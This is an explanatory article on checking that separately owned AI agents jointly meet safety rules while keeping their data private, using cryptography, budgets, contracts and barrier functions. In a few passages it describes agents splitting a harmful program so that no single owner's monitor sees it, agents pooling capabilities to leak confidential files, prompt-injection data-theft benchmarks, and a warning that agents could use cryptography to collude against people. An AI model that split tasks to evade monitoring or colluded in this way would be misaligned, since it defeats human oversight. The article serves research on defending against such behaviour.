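# Verifying that AI agents jointly respect safety constraints without disclosing their models, policies or data

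## What does it mean to verify joint safety without disclosure?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a trained model, that acts for a person or an organisation, such as by placing orders, scheduling machines or steering a vehicle. Agents with different owners can share a road, a market or a power line, where some safety rules apply to the combined actions of all the agents. Verifying joint safety without disclosure means confirming that the agents together satisfy such a rule while each owner keeps its model, data and plans private. The methods come mostly from cryptography and hardware security.

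Suppose three companies have factories that draw power from one line, which can carry 100 megawatts. The companies' agents plan to draw 40, 35 and 20 megawatts over the next hour. The total is 95, so the plan is safe. If the third company's agent planned to draw 30 megawatts instead, the total would be 105, and no company could tell from its own figure that the plan was unsafe. But no company wants to reveal its figure, because competitors could use it to estimate how much the factory is producing. The companies only need a trustworthy answer to whether the total is at most 100.

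### The formal setting

Each agent i, from 1 to n, has a private state sᵢ, which is the information it acts on, such as its sensor readings or order book. Its policy πᵢ, which may be a trained model, turns that state into a proposed action aᵢ = πᵢ(sᵢ). A joint constraint is a safety rule on the combined actions, written as a function C that takes all n actions and returns "safe" or "unsafe". For the power line, C(a₁, a₂, a₃) returns "safe" exactly when a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 100. In general, nobody can evaluate C from one action alone, so agents that each behave acceptably can still break the rule together.

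A sum is an unusually kind rule. Each company contributes one term, and a company that draws less than it planned can only help. For a rule without these comforts, take two craft, say the delivery drones of rival firms, that must stay at least d kilometres apart. If their planned positions at some moment are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) on a flat map, the rule is:

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ d²

Let d be 3, and suppose the drones plan to be at (2, 1) and (5, 5). The left side is 9 + 16 = 25 and the right side is 9, so the plan is safe, with the drones 5 kilometres apart. But expanding the first bracket gives a term containing x₁x₂, which neither firm can compute alone because each coordinate is a different firm's secret. No direction of movement is always safe either, since flying one kilometre further east can take a drone out of danger or into it, depending on where the other drone is. The rule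 must also hold at every moment of both flights, so the firms need either a large number of checks or one check that covers whole routes.

### What is secret, and what the check answers

"Without disclosure" is ambiguous because owners have different things to hide. An owner may want to hide an action, such as drawing 40 megawatts, and the data behind it, such as the order book that explains the draw. The policy may be secret too, because a trained model is expensive to produce and anyone who obtains a copy can use it or search it for weaknesses. Sometimes the rule itself is secret. For example, a grid operator may prefer not to publish the exact load at which a line fails. A method that hides the three draws may not hide the models that chose them, so calling a check "private" means little unless one knows which of these it protects.

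Checks also differ in the question they answer.

- An *action check* asks whether these particular actions are safe, that is, whether C(a₁, …, aₙ) = "safe".
- A *policy check* asks whether every joint action that the policies can produce is safe: whether C(π₁(s₁), …, πₙ(sₙ)) = "safe" for all states in an agreed range.
- An *origin check* asks whether an action really came from a particular policy: whether aᵢ = πᵢ(sᵢ) for a policy πᵢ that the owner fixed beforehand.

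A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose each company's policy allows its agent to draw up to 50 megawatts. The plan of 40, 35 and 20 passes the action check, but the policies fail the policy check because the three agents could together draw 150. If the companies retrain their agents so that none ever draws more than 33, the policies pass, with a worst case of 99. That result gives no protection if one company secretly runs a different program, which only an origin check would catch.

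A policy check is more useful than an action check because the companies would have to repeat an action check every hour, but it is also much harder. Three draws in whole megawatts from 0 to 50 give only 132,651 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The states that lead a trained model to choose a particular draw (camera images, messages, market data) are far too many to list. Many models also choose partly at random, so an origin check requires the owner to fix the random numbers as well as the model before anyone can say that a given policy produced a given action.

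### Why not disclose everything, or take the agent's word?

In many shared systems, participants disclose their data. Airliners broadcast their positions, and grid operators collect schedules from the power plants they dispatch. Owners who accept such disclosure don't need the methods described below.

Some parties will not accept disclosure because it is permanent. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, gives this problem as one example of what secure contracts between AI agents might one day solve. According to ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026), whoever shares sensitive data today has to trust the recipient to delete it and cannot confirm the deletion, which discourages sharing in high-stakes dealings such as mergers. Disclosing to a neutral platform instead of to competitors shifts the problem to the platform. ARIA objects that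 such a platform controls identity, rules and fees, and becomes a single point that can see everything. Human auditors are the traditional compromise. They can keep secrets, but they are slow and expensive compared with agents that negotiate in seconds.

Disclosure also proves less than one might think. A company that announces "35 megawatts" to the whole world has still only made a statement.

The other simple answer is to let each agent state that it complies and to believe it. In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, Martin Kleppmann (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, imagines a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a component supplier. The suppliers' agents may be fraudsters offering goods they do not have, and the manufacturer's agent cannot tell without a shared history or a reputation to go by. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure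 for AI agents* adds that such a supplier might claim to meet the specification, have a low carbon footprint and be financially stable, but the records that would settle each claim are confidential.

A company on the power line has an incentive to understate its demand. If it wants 45 megawatts and states 35, it gets its power and every stated number looks reasonable, but the real total is 40 + 45 + 20 = 105. A faulty meter or a manipulated input can produce the same false figure even when the company's agent is honest, so a useful check cannot depend on the agents' good character. ARIA makes a strong version of this claim, that work on coordination can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This seems right for joint constraints, because C depends on the agents' actions and not on their motives. But a misaligned agent may still not carry out the action that passed the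 check.

### The basic tools

A **commitment** is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. It must be hiding (nobody can read the secret from it) and binding (the owner cannot later open it to a different secret). A common way to make one is with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse or match with other data. The first company combines "40" with a long random string and publishes the hash of the two. If it hashed "40" alone, a competitor could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

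A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. The statement might be "the number in my commitment is at most 50". Three properties define such a proof:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover succeeds only with negligible probability.
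- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of everything it saw without access to the secret, so what it saw cannot have taught it anything about the secret except that the statement holds.

In its basic form, this tool requires a prover who knows every secret in the statement. No company knows all three draws, so none can use that form to prove that the draws sum to at most 100.

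**Secure multiparty computation** fills that gap with a protocol that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. The protocol is secure if taking part reveals no more than handing the inputs to an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy outsider who announces the answer and forgets the rest. The three companies would enter 40, 35 and 20 and learn "safe", along with whatever they can infer from that answer. For example, the company that draws 40 would know that the other two draw at most 60 between them.

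The strength such a protocol needs depends on who might attack it. A **semi-honest** party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, for instance by storing and analysing every message. A **malicious** party may also break the protocol, by sending malformed messages or stopping halfway. Protecting against malicious parties generally requires more computation and communication. This protection does not by itself prevent a company from entering 35 when it means to draw 45, because the protocol does not check whether the input is true.

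The hardware route uses **attestation**, a statement signed with a key inside a chip about which program is running in a trusted execution environment. This environment is an isolated area of the processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The three companies could check the attestation to confirm that the environment is running the small adding program they agreed on, then send it their figures. They would have to trust the chip's maker and anyone who has had physical access to the chip.

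According to ARIA, secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees than advanced cryptography, which is not yet practical for many applications. It suggests hardware for low-stakes interactions, and cryptography where the stakes are higher and the computation is either light or able to tolerate a large overhead. Checking a safety rule on a power line is high-stakes but requires only two additions and a comparison. Running a large model inside a cryptographic protocol takes far more computation, so an action check on the line is much easier than an origin check on the models behind it.

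*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, applies the same tools to single AI systems. It uses zero-knowledge proofs to support claims about a model's performance and fairness without revealing its weights, and multiparty computation and trusted hardware to let language models retrieve private documents. South defines verifiability as the ability to confirm specific properties of an AI system or other claims about it, and notes that privacy can conflict with auditability, the ability to trace what a system did. Joint constraints make this conflict worse because the evidence is split among parties who may be rivals, and nobody is entitled to see all of it.

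Kleppmann grants, as an objection to his own project, that cryptography can only prove how one number relates to another. This leaves open how it could prove anything about a factory. CCTI plans to use attestation mechanisms that bind data to its source, and to build proofs on top of them. This is still a hypothesis, as the centre itself says.

### Who is working on this, and why now

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is the largest organised effort with this aim. Kleppmann describes ARIA as about three years old and modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, but with a civilian remit. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives a budget of £49.8 million for tools that let agents interact securely in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences.

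ARIA argues that the timing is right because agents are becoming more capable, AI is acting more directly on the physical world, and advanced cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical. The thesis divides a secure agent's work into four steps. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into precise security rules, negotiates a shared set of rules with other agents, designs and runs a protocol that enforces them, and reports back in a form the user can check. The negotiation produces C in the notation above, a step the power-line example skips by assuming that everyone already accepts the cap. ARIA also warns that agents that are good at cryptography could use it to collude against people, and that making the physical world easier to verify could make it easier to surveil.

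The money goes to three tracks. The Tooling track funds open-source agents and components, and the Fundamental Research track funds theory and new ways to anchor trust in physical objects. ARIA offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million across these two tracks. The third track, the Arena, is a testing ground where agents compete and others attack them.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams in Tooling. One is CCTI, with a grant of £2.4 million, according to Kleppmann. Another, led by Amanda Prorok at Cambridge, embeds watermarks in robots' movements to certify their policies. In effect, this lets an observer check a policy's origin without access to the robot's internals. Samuele Marro leads a third, on the automated design of interaction protocols. It follows an exploratory project on negotiation and contract enforcement between language-model agents that do not trust each other, as Marro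 describes it in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*. The research track starts with two teams, and ARIA mentions "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer, among their topics.

The Arena could show whether these methods work against real adversaries. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, it will be a physical space in the UK where agents run autonomous organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA set aside an initial prize pool of £8 million and plans to score each agent on how well it completes its task and respects its security rules. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, listed a budget of about £10 million over three years for a partner to build the Arena.

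The Arena is behind schedule. In its request for a building partner, ARIA planned a launch in the third quarter of 2026, and in its February call for proposals it expected the Arena to be live by the fourth. It now gives early 2027, has named Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design as the builders, and has released an initial specification for comment. There are no Arena results yet, and future results may bear only indirectly on joint constraints. The sample challenges in ARIA's thesis include finding the overlap between two private data sets without leaking the rest, and producing an unforgeable receipt for a robot's action. None of them involves a cap on what several agents do together or a minimum distance between them, though a comic at the front of the same document shows a drone delivering bread by a private, collision-free route.

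## When can a joint rule be split into separate checks?

The simplest way to verify a joint constraint without disclosure would be for each owner to check its own agent in private and announce only that it passed. This works for some rules, but it fails in its most obvious form, where each owner confirms only that its agent is harmless when acting alone.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a counterexample with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ gains f. For instance, u₁ could be reading a firm's confidential files, u₂ sending email to outsiders, and f leaking the files. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can never reach f, but two agents with one each can reach it together.

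The proof assumes that somebody knows every such dependency and that agents never lose a capability once they have it. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The result depends on "and" dependencies, in which unlocking a capability requires several others together. If a single capability were always enough to unlock the next, two agents together could reach only what one of them could already reach alone. Spera finds "and" dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents, though that figure counts ordinary dependencies between tools, not dangerous ones.

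Spera also gives an exact test for whether a group of agents is unsafe. It uses a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of capabilities that unlock something forbidden but would not if any one capability were missing. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. Compiling the list can be very slow, but checking a group against it is quick. However, pooling the capabilities requires knowing what every agent can do.

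Messages between agents cause a different failure. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes two agents. One sends a number, say 7, and stops. The other waits for a message, runs a dangerous program if the message is 7, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message. When they run together, the receiver gets the 7 and runs the dangerous program.

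This result is limited because "safe in isolation" here means safe when no messages arrive. A tester who sent the receiver every possible number would find the unsafe behaviour, but that approach helps little with real agents, whose messages can be any text. Franco and Gershenson show that one can always decide whether the whole system is safe if its agents are deterministic and have finite memory, and if there is a procedure for recognising dangerous programs. One runs all the agents together until the system stops or repeats itself. But for two agents that each remember ten entries of 0 or 1, their bound on the number of steps is already about a trillion.

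Their last construction matters most when the agents have different owners. One agent runs a program that scrambles some data and passes the result to another agent, whose program unscrambles it and does the harmful work. Neither program alone computes the same function as the dangerous program, but the two in sequence do. The example depends on a narrow definition of danger, since a person who read the second program would probably recognise the danger. Even so, an owner who monitors only its own agent gets half the evidence, and a better monitor would not help because the other half is on another owner's machine.

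Both papers refute one particular check, not separate checks in general, and owners can adopt a stricter one. If every owner confirms that its agent lacks u₁, no group of agents can jointly reach f. But this check also rejects agents that would have used u₁ harmlessly. Most ways of splitting a joint rule make a similar tradeoff, rejecting some safe agents to rule out unsafe combinations.

### Budgets

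For the power line, the stricter check is a budget. Give each company i a ceiling bᵢ, and choose the ceilings so that they add up to at most 100 megawatts. If every draw satisfies aᵢ ≤ bᵢ, then

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 100,

and the joint rule holds. Each company can check its own draw, and a zero-knowledge proof can convince the others that it stayed within its budget. A company whose agent can never exceed its budget has also passed its part of a policy check.

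Equal budgets would give each company a third of the line, or 33.3 megawatts. The planned draws are 40, 35 and 20 megawatts, so equal budgets reject two companies' plans even though the total of 95 is within the line's limit. Budgets of 45, 35 and 20 allow all three plans, but they also reveal the most that each factory will use, and two of them equal the planned draws exactly. A budget that closely fits a company's plan therefore reveals roughly the draw it was meant to keep private.

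Fixed budgets reject most safe combinations. Of the 132,651 combinations of whole-megawatt draws from 0 to 50, 110,551 are safe. Equal budgets of 33 accept 39,304 of these, or about 36%. Budgets of 45, 35 and 20 accept only 31%, and no fixed budgets accept more than 37%. Companies do not choose their draws at random, so budgets that follow their usual demand will do better in practice than these percentages suggest. But when the third factory closes for the day, its 20 megawatts stay unused unless the companies renegotiate, and the others would then learn that something has changed there.

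The loss depends on how much room the line has. If it could carry 150 megawatts, budgets of 50 would reject nothing.

### Promises that depend on other promises

A budget is an unconditional promise, but many promises make sense only under a condition. Engineers write these as assume-guarantee contracts, which pair an assumption about the rest of the system with a guarantee about one component. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract for a refund agent assumes that another service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit.

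The usual notation, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) sets out, is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. It means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. The basic rule of inference is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

M₁ ∥ M₂ stands for the two components running together, and "true" is an empty assumption. Suppose only two companies share the line. Let A be "M₂ draws at most 40" and P be "the total is at most 100". One owner shows that its agent M₁ never draws more than 60, so P holds whenever A does. The other shows that M₂ never draws more than 40, whatever M₁ does. Each owner can prove its half in private, and only A and P have to be public.

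*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a rule of this form is sound and complete for programs that communicate with each other. Soundness means that the rule never approves an unsafe pair, and completeness means that every safe pair can be proved safe using some assumption A. The completeness proof uses M₂ itself as A. The one assumption certain to work is therefore a full description of the other agent, which its owner wants to hide. A looser assumption reveals less but may be too weak to prove that a safe pair is safe.

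Circular promises are more dangerous. Suppose each of the two companies promises to draw at most 50 megawatts *if the other does*, and both then draw 80. The line is carrying 160 megawatts, but neither company has broken its promise, because the other drew more than 50. The basic rule prevents this by requiring M₂ to establish A without assuming anything. Valid circular rules exist, but they require more than two promises that each depend on the other. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, for example, has one with a third premise.

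The rule in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) covers components that behave partly at random. For the power line, a simpler fix is to make each company's promise depend on past hours. Each promises to draw at most 50 in the coming hour if the other has drawn at most 50 in every hour so far. The first hour has no earlier hours, so both must comply. Both must then comply in the second hour, and so on.

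Contracts are standard for conventional software, but much less so for agents built on language models. To use one, an owner must be able to prove what its own agent guarantees. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems piece by piece, and it calls adapting contracts to agents with unpredictable outputs an open challenge.

### Keeping a minimum distance

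Two drones can keep a minimum distance apart by dividing the airspace, although they cannot divide the distance itself as companies divide megawatts. If one drone stays west of the line x = 2 and the other stays east of x = 5, with x in kilometres, they are always at least 3 kilometres apart, and neither has to reveal where in its zone it is. Like a megawatt budget, this division is wasteful, because it forbids a drone from crossing its boundary even when the other drone is far away.

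A more flexible method lets the drones share their positions and limits how fast they may approach each other. Write p₁ and p₂ for the positions and define

h = |p₁ − p₂|² − d².

The drones are far enough apart exactly when h is at least zero. Now require that at every moment

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the owners agree on. This is a barrier condition. It allows h to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so if h starts above zero it can never fall below zero.

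If the drones have velocities v₁ and v₂, differentiating h gives

dh/dt = 2(p₁ − p₂)·v₁ − 2(p₁ − p₂)·v₂.

The rule on distance contained products of the two firms' secrets. Once the positions are public, this expression has one term for each drone, and each term contains only that drone's own velocity. So each drone can carry half of the requirement:

2(p₁ − p₂)·v₁ ≥ −αh/2 and −2(p₁ − p₂)·v₂ ≥ −αh/2.

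Adding the two inequalities gives back the joint condition.

If the same two drones as before are 5 kilometres apart, with d = 3 and α = 1 per minute, then h is 25 − 9 = 16. Each drone's half of the rule lets it approach the other at up to 0.8 kilometres per minute. Flying sideways or away is unrestricted at that moment. The speed limit falls as the drones get closer and reaches zero at 3 kilometres.

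The split still rejects some safe actions. If one drone hovers, the other could safely approach at 1.6 kilometres per minute, but its half of the requirement limits it to 0.8.

The policy stays private, including the drone's destination and the reasons for going there. The condition restricts only the policy's output command, so it works with any policy. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses it this way, changing an existing controller's commands as little as possible while preventing collisions. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where remote users run their own programs on a shared group of robots. The laboratory's software alters a user's command only when a collision is imminent. Velocities are harder to hide than policies, because anyone who receives a drone's position every second can work out its velocity.

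Real craft also cannot change velocity instantly, because their motors control acceleration. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the condition for this case in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*. This version still splits into one part per robot, but each robot now needs the other's velocity as well as its position.

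They also show why equal halves can be a bad choice. A robot that steers like a car cannot slide sideways, so its half may require a movement it cannot make. Their method gives the more manoeuvrable robot a larger share. In simulations with up to 30 robots, it completed many tasks with few safety violations, but it did not eliminate them. To set the shares this way, the robots' owners must agree on what each robot can do, which may itself be a trade secret.

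When a robot cannot meet its share, it needs a fallback. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), the robots slow to a stop. According to the paper, this can leave them blocking each other indefinitely. A delivery drone that must keep moving to stay airborne cannot use this fallback.

### Forbidden combinations of actions

Spera's example, a leak of confidential files, involves no quantity that agents could divide. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead uses a list of forbidden pairs of action types, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Every action an agent proposes passes through a gateway, a program outside the model that records which types of action have occurred in the session. The gateway blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair.

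Muruaga proves that no sequence of actions permitted by the gateway can produce a forbidden outcome if each such outcome requires some pair of action types. When an agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already on record, so the gateway refuses the second. The proof depends on three assumptions.

- The list is complete, so it contains at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome.
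- The gateway admits actions one at a time. Otherwise two agents could each get approval before the other's action was on record.
- The list does not change during a session.

Completeness is the hardest of these to ensure. On 544 simulated data-theft attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, the full list blocked every attack. After Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. The method also cannot prevent harm that takes only one permitted action, and 60.4% of such attacks in the same benchmark succeeded. It also prevents some useful work. With Muruaga's whole system running, which includes several other checks, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks when a simulated human could approve exceptions, and 13.9 points fewer without one.

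This is not really a split into separate checks, because the gateway decides on each action using the history of the whole session, which somebody has to hold. Muruaga accepts that an attacker can read in one session and send in another without triggering the rule. Two companies with separate gateways would have the same gap, because each gateway would record only one of the two actions. Separate checks could close it only if both companies banned one of the two actions outright. Otherwise, their gateways would have to compare records.

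### Checking agents in pairs

With many agents, a rule may split into pairs even if it does not split into individuals. A collision always involves two craft, so a group is free of collisions if every pair is. When collisions are a matter of probability, one can add up the pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(that pair collides).

This inequality, the union bound, holds even if the collisions are not independent of each other.

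Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for targets. The drones' policies are neural networks, which are too complex to verify directly. So Farooq and Iqbal train a decision tree to imitate each network, and each tree chooses the same action as its network 97.9% of the time on average. They then give the trees to a model checker, a program that works through the states a system can reach and calculates how likely a violation is.

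For five drones, the calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The system met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. With three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the whole group at once, which gave 0.10%, while adding up the pairs gave 0.12%. Adding up the pairs overstated the risk only slightly there, but the overestimate gets worse as the group grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03% per pair the bound is 1.35%, which fails the 1% limit even if the real risk is well below it.

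Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that these figures are estimates, not guarantees. To check a pair, they need a model of how the other drones behave, which they estimate from 1,000 trial runs. They put the worst-case error from this at 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. That is more than the entire 1% limit, so they are wrong to say that the total remains well below it. They have better evidence from a separate test, in which they ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated missions and found collisions in 0.2%.

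The method was not designed for privacy. Whoever runs it needs every drone's policy and recordings of all the drones flying together. Checking pairs could still help owners keep their information private, since a private computation is easier to arrange between two firms than among seven.

Checking the companies in pairs would not catch an overloaded power line. In the unsafe plan of 40, 35 and 30 megawatts, no two companies together draw more than 75 megawatts, which is within the line's limit.

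### Which rules split, and at what cost

A rule splits exactly if separate checks accept every safe plan and reject every unsafe one. This can be tested by swapping one agent's part between two safe plans. If the rule splits exactly, the mixed plans must also be safe, because every part has already passed its own check.

The power line fails this test. Draws of 50, 30 and 20 are safe, and so are draws of 30, 50 and 20, but combining the first company's 50 from one plan with the second company's 50 from the other gives an unsafe total of 120. Franco and Gershenson apply the same kind of swap to their agents. A sender of 7 is safe with a receiver that waits for 8, and a sender of 8 is safe with a receiver that waits for 7. Swapping the receivers makes both pairs dangerous. So no list of approved agents can allow all the safe pairs and only those.

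A rule splits exactly into separate checks only if it amounts to a rule for each individual agent, even if it is worded collectively. For example, "The drones must together spend no time over the hospital" holds exactly when each drone stays away from the hospital.

A cap on a total, a minimum distance and a ban on some combination of actions can be split into separate checks only if those checks also reject some safe actions. This trade-off is often worthwhile. If the line has plenty of spare capacity, or the sky is nearly empty, owners lose little by accepting budgets or speed limits, and they avoid a great deal of cryptography.

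Splitting a joint rule becomes less worthwhile when the companies need almost all of the line's capacity and their demand changes every hour, or when two firms each legitimately need one half of a forbidden pair. Drones that must cross each other's airspace while hiding their positions cannot split the rule at all, because their speed limits depend on where both of them are. In these cases the owners need a joint computation on the secret values.

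## How can agents compute a shared check on numbers none of them reveals?

Secure multiparty computation lets the companies on the power line check their total draw without fixed budgets or a referee who sees the figures. Each company hides its draw among random numbers. The companies then do the arithmetic on the hidden values and reveal only whether the plan is safe. The main techniques are secret sharing, garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption.

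### Adding numbers in pieces

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that add up to it. The companies, A, B and C, plan to draw 40, 35 and 20 megawatts. They agree to do all sums modulo 1009, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1009.

To share its 40, company A picks 612 and 305 at random and then calculates the last share, 132, so that 612 + 305 + 132 = 1049, which is 40 modulo 1009. It keeps 612, sends 305 to B and sends 132 to C. The others share their draws in the same way.

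| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 40 | 612 | 305 | 132 |
| Shares of B's 35 | 200 | 700 | 144 |
| Shares of C's 20 | 901 | 58 | 70 |
| Column sum, modulo 1009 | 704 | 54 | 346 |

Each company adds up the column it holds. The three column sums come to 704 + 54 + 346 = 1104, which is 95 modulo 1009. This matches the total of the three draws because adding the table by columns gives the same total as adding it by rows.

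Two of A's three shares reveal nothing about its draw. Suppose B and C pool the shares they received from A, 305 and 132. If the missing share is 592, A's draw is 20. If it is 612, the draw is 40, and if it is 622, the draw is 50. A chose its shares so that every possibility is equally likely, so B and C can't work out the draw however much computing power they have. The modulus only has to exceed any total that could occur, since otherwise a draw of 1,010 megawatts would look like 1.

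*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) applies this kind of sum to banks, whose positions are trade secrets but whose combined risk regulators need to know. It shows how the banks can compute totals and measures of concentration from their private figures without a trusted third party. The banks reveal the total because the regulator needs it, but the companies on the power line should keep theirs secret.

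### From a total to a single bit

If the companies revealed the total of 95, A would learn that B and C draw exactly 55 between them. If A also knew that C's factory was closed that day, it would know B's exact draw. B and C could combine their figures to work out that A draws 40. The answer "safe" gives A only an upper limit on what B and C draw together.

So the companies have to compare the total with 100 while it is still hidden. Addition was easy because each company could work on its own column, but whether the total exceeds 100 depends on all three column sums. The companies usually write the comparison as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that act on bits, and evaluate it on secret-shared bits.

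This circuit adds the three column sums as ordinary numbers, which gives 1104. It then tests whether the total is between 0 and 100, between 1009 and 1109, or between 2018 and 2118. These ranges contain every possible total that leaves a remainder of at most 100 when divided by 1009. Since 1104 is in the middle range, the output is "safe". If C planned to draw 30 instead, and shared it as 901, 58 and 80, the total would be 1114, which is outside all three ranges, so the output would be "unsafe".

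One way to evaluate the circuit is the GMW protocol, named after Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) first describes it for two parties. Each party holds one share of every bit. The bit is the XOR of the two shares, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The parties can evaluate an XOR gate without exchanging messages, because each can apply XOR to its own shares of the gate's two inputs.

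An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, does need messages. Its result depends on both parties' shares, but each party holds only two shares, which have four possible combinations. One party, the sender, therefore calculates the result for each combination the other party, the receiver, could hold. It masks all four results with the same random bit and offers them through *oblivious transfer*. This protocol lets the receiver obtain one of several secrets without learning anything about the rest, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver took. The receiver takes the masked result that matches its shares. That masked result and the random bit are the two parties' shares of the gate's output, and neither party knows the output.

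With three companies, each pair handles the part of the calculation that involves its own shares. After the last gate, the companies exchange their shares of the answer, which is a single bit.

The comparison needs fewer than a hundred AND gates. For three draws, the companies could skip the additive shares and feed the draws straight into a circuit. Additive shares become useful when there are many numbers to add, such as a thousand agents' draws, because adding them requires no messages beyond the original shares.

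### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit is an encrypted circuit that one party prepares and another evaluates. It suits checks for forbidden pairs of actions, where one company's agent may have read confidential data and another's may have sent a message to outsiders. Each company's gateway holds one bit recording whether its own agent has taken the action in question. The companies can check the joint rule by evaluating a single AND gate.

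1. One company, the garbler, creates two random keys for each company's bit. One key stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. The garbler writes a table with a row for each of the four combinations of bits. Three rows contain "allowed" and one contains "forbidden". It encrypts each row with the two matching keys, shuffles the rows and sends them to the other company, the evaluator.
3. The garbler sends the key for its own bit. The key is random, so the evaluator cannot tell which bit it stands for.
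4. The evaluator gets the key for its own bit by oblivious transfer, so the garbler does not learn the bit.
5. The evaluator's two keys open exactly one row. It reads the answer and reports it.

In a larger circuit, the rows of each inner gate contain keys for the next gate instead of answers. The evaluator works through the circuit with one key for each wire and learns the meanings of only the final output keys.

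A single gate does little to hide the inputs. If the evaluator's agent sent a message and the result is "allowed", the evaluator can infer that the garbler's agent has read nothing. Any method that returned this answer would reveal the same thing.

Garbled circuits require sending a lot of data because of their tables. Evans and colleagues describe improvements that need only two encrypted values for an ordinary gate, such as AND, and none for an XOR gate. With 128-bit keys, each AND gate takes 32 bytes, so a circuit with a hundred of them takes about 3 kilobytes. The basic protocol is for two parties, but there are extensions for more.

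### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers by someone who cannot decrypt them. In the Paillier scheme, the encryption of a number m is

Enc(m) = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²,

where g and n are public and r is a fresh random number. Multiplying Enc(a) by Enc(b) adds the exponents of g, so it gives an encryption of a + b. Raising Enc(a) to the power k gives an encryption of k·a.

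This is enough to calculate the distance between two drones. Take the drones at (2, 1) and (5, 5) again, which must stay 3 kilometres apart. The squared distance is

(x₁² + y₁²) + (x₂² + y₂²) − 2x₂·x₁ − 2y₂·y₁.

The western firm, whose drone is at (2, 1), creates the keys and sends encryptions of 5, 2 and 1: the sum of its squared coordinates, then each coordinate. The eastern firm knows its own coordinates, so it can compute an encryption of

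5 + 50 − 10·2 − 10·1 = 25

without learning any of the encrypted numbers or the result.

If it returned this encryption, the western firm would decrypt it and learn that the other drone is 5 kilometres away. Three such distances from different places would pin down a stationary drone. So the eastern firm first adds a random number, say 400. The western firm decrypts 425, the eastern firm knows 400, and the firms now hold two numbers whose difference is 25. A small garbled circuit can compare that difference with 9 and output only "safe". (A real protocol would use a much larger random number, because 425 on its own gives a rough idea of the distance.)

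Paillier works here because one factor in each product is not encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes either another exchange of messages or *fully* homomorphic encryption, which supports both addition and multiplication. Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) explain why fully homomorphic encryption is slow in *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data*. Each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows a little with each addition and a lot with each multiplication. Before the noise makes decryption impossible, the computer must reduce it in a slow step called bootstrapping. There is also no direct way to compare two encrypted numbers.

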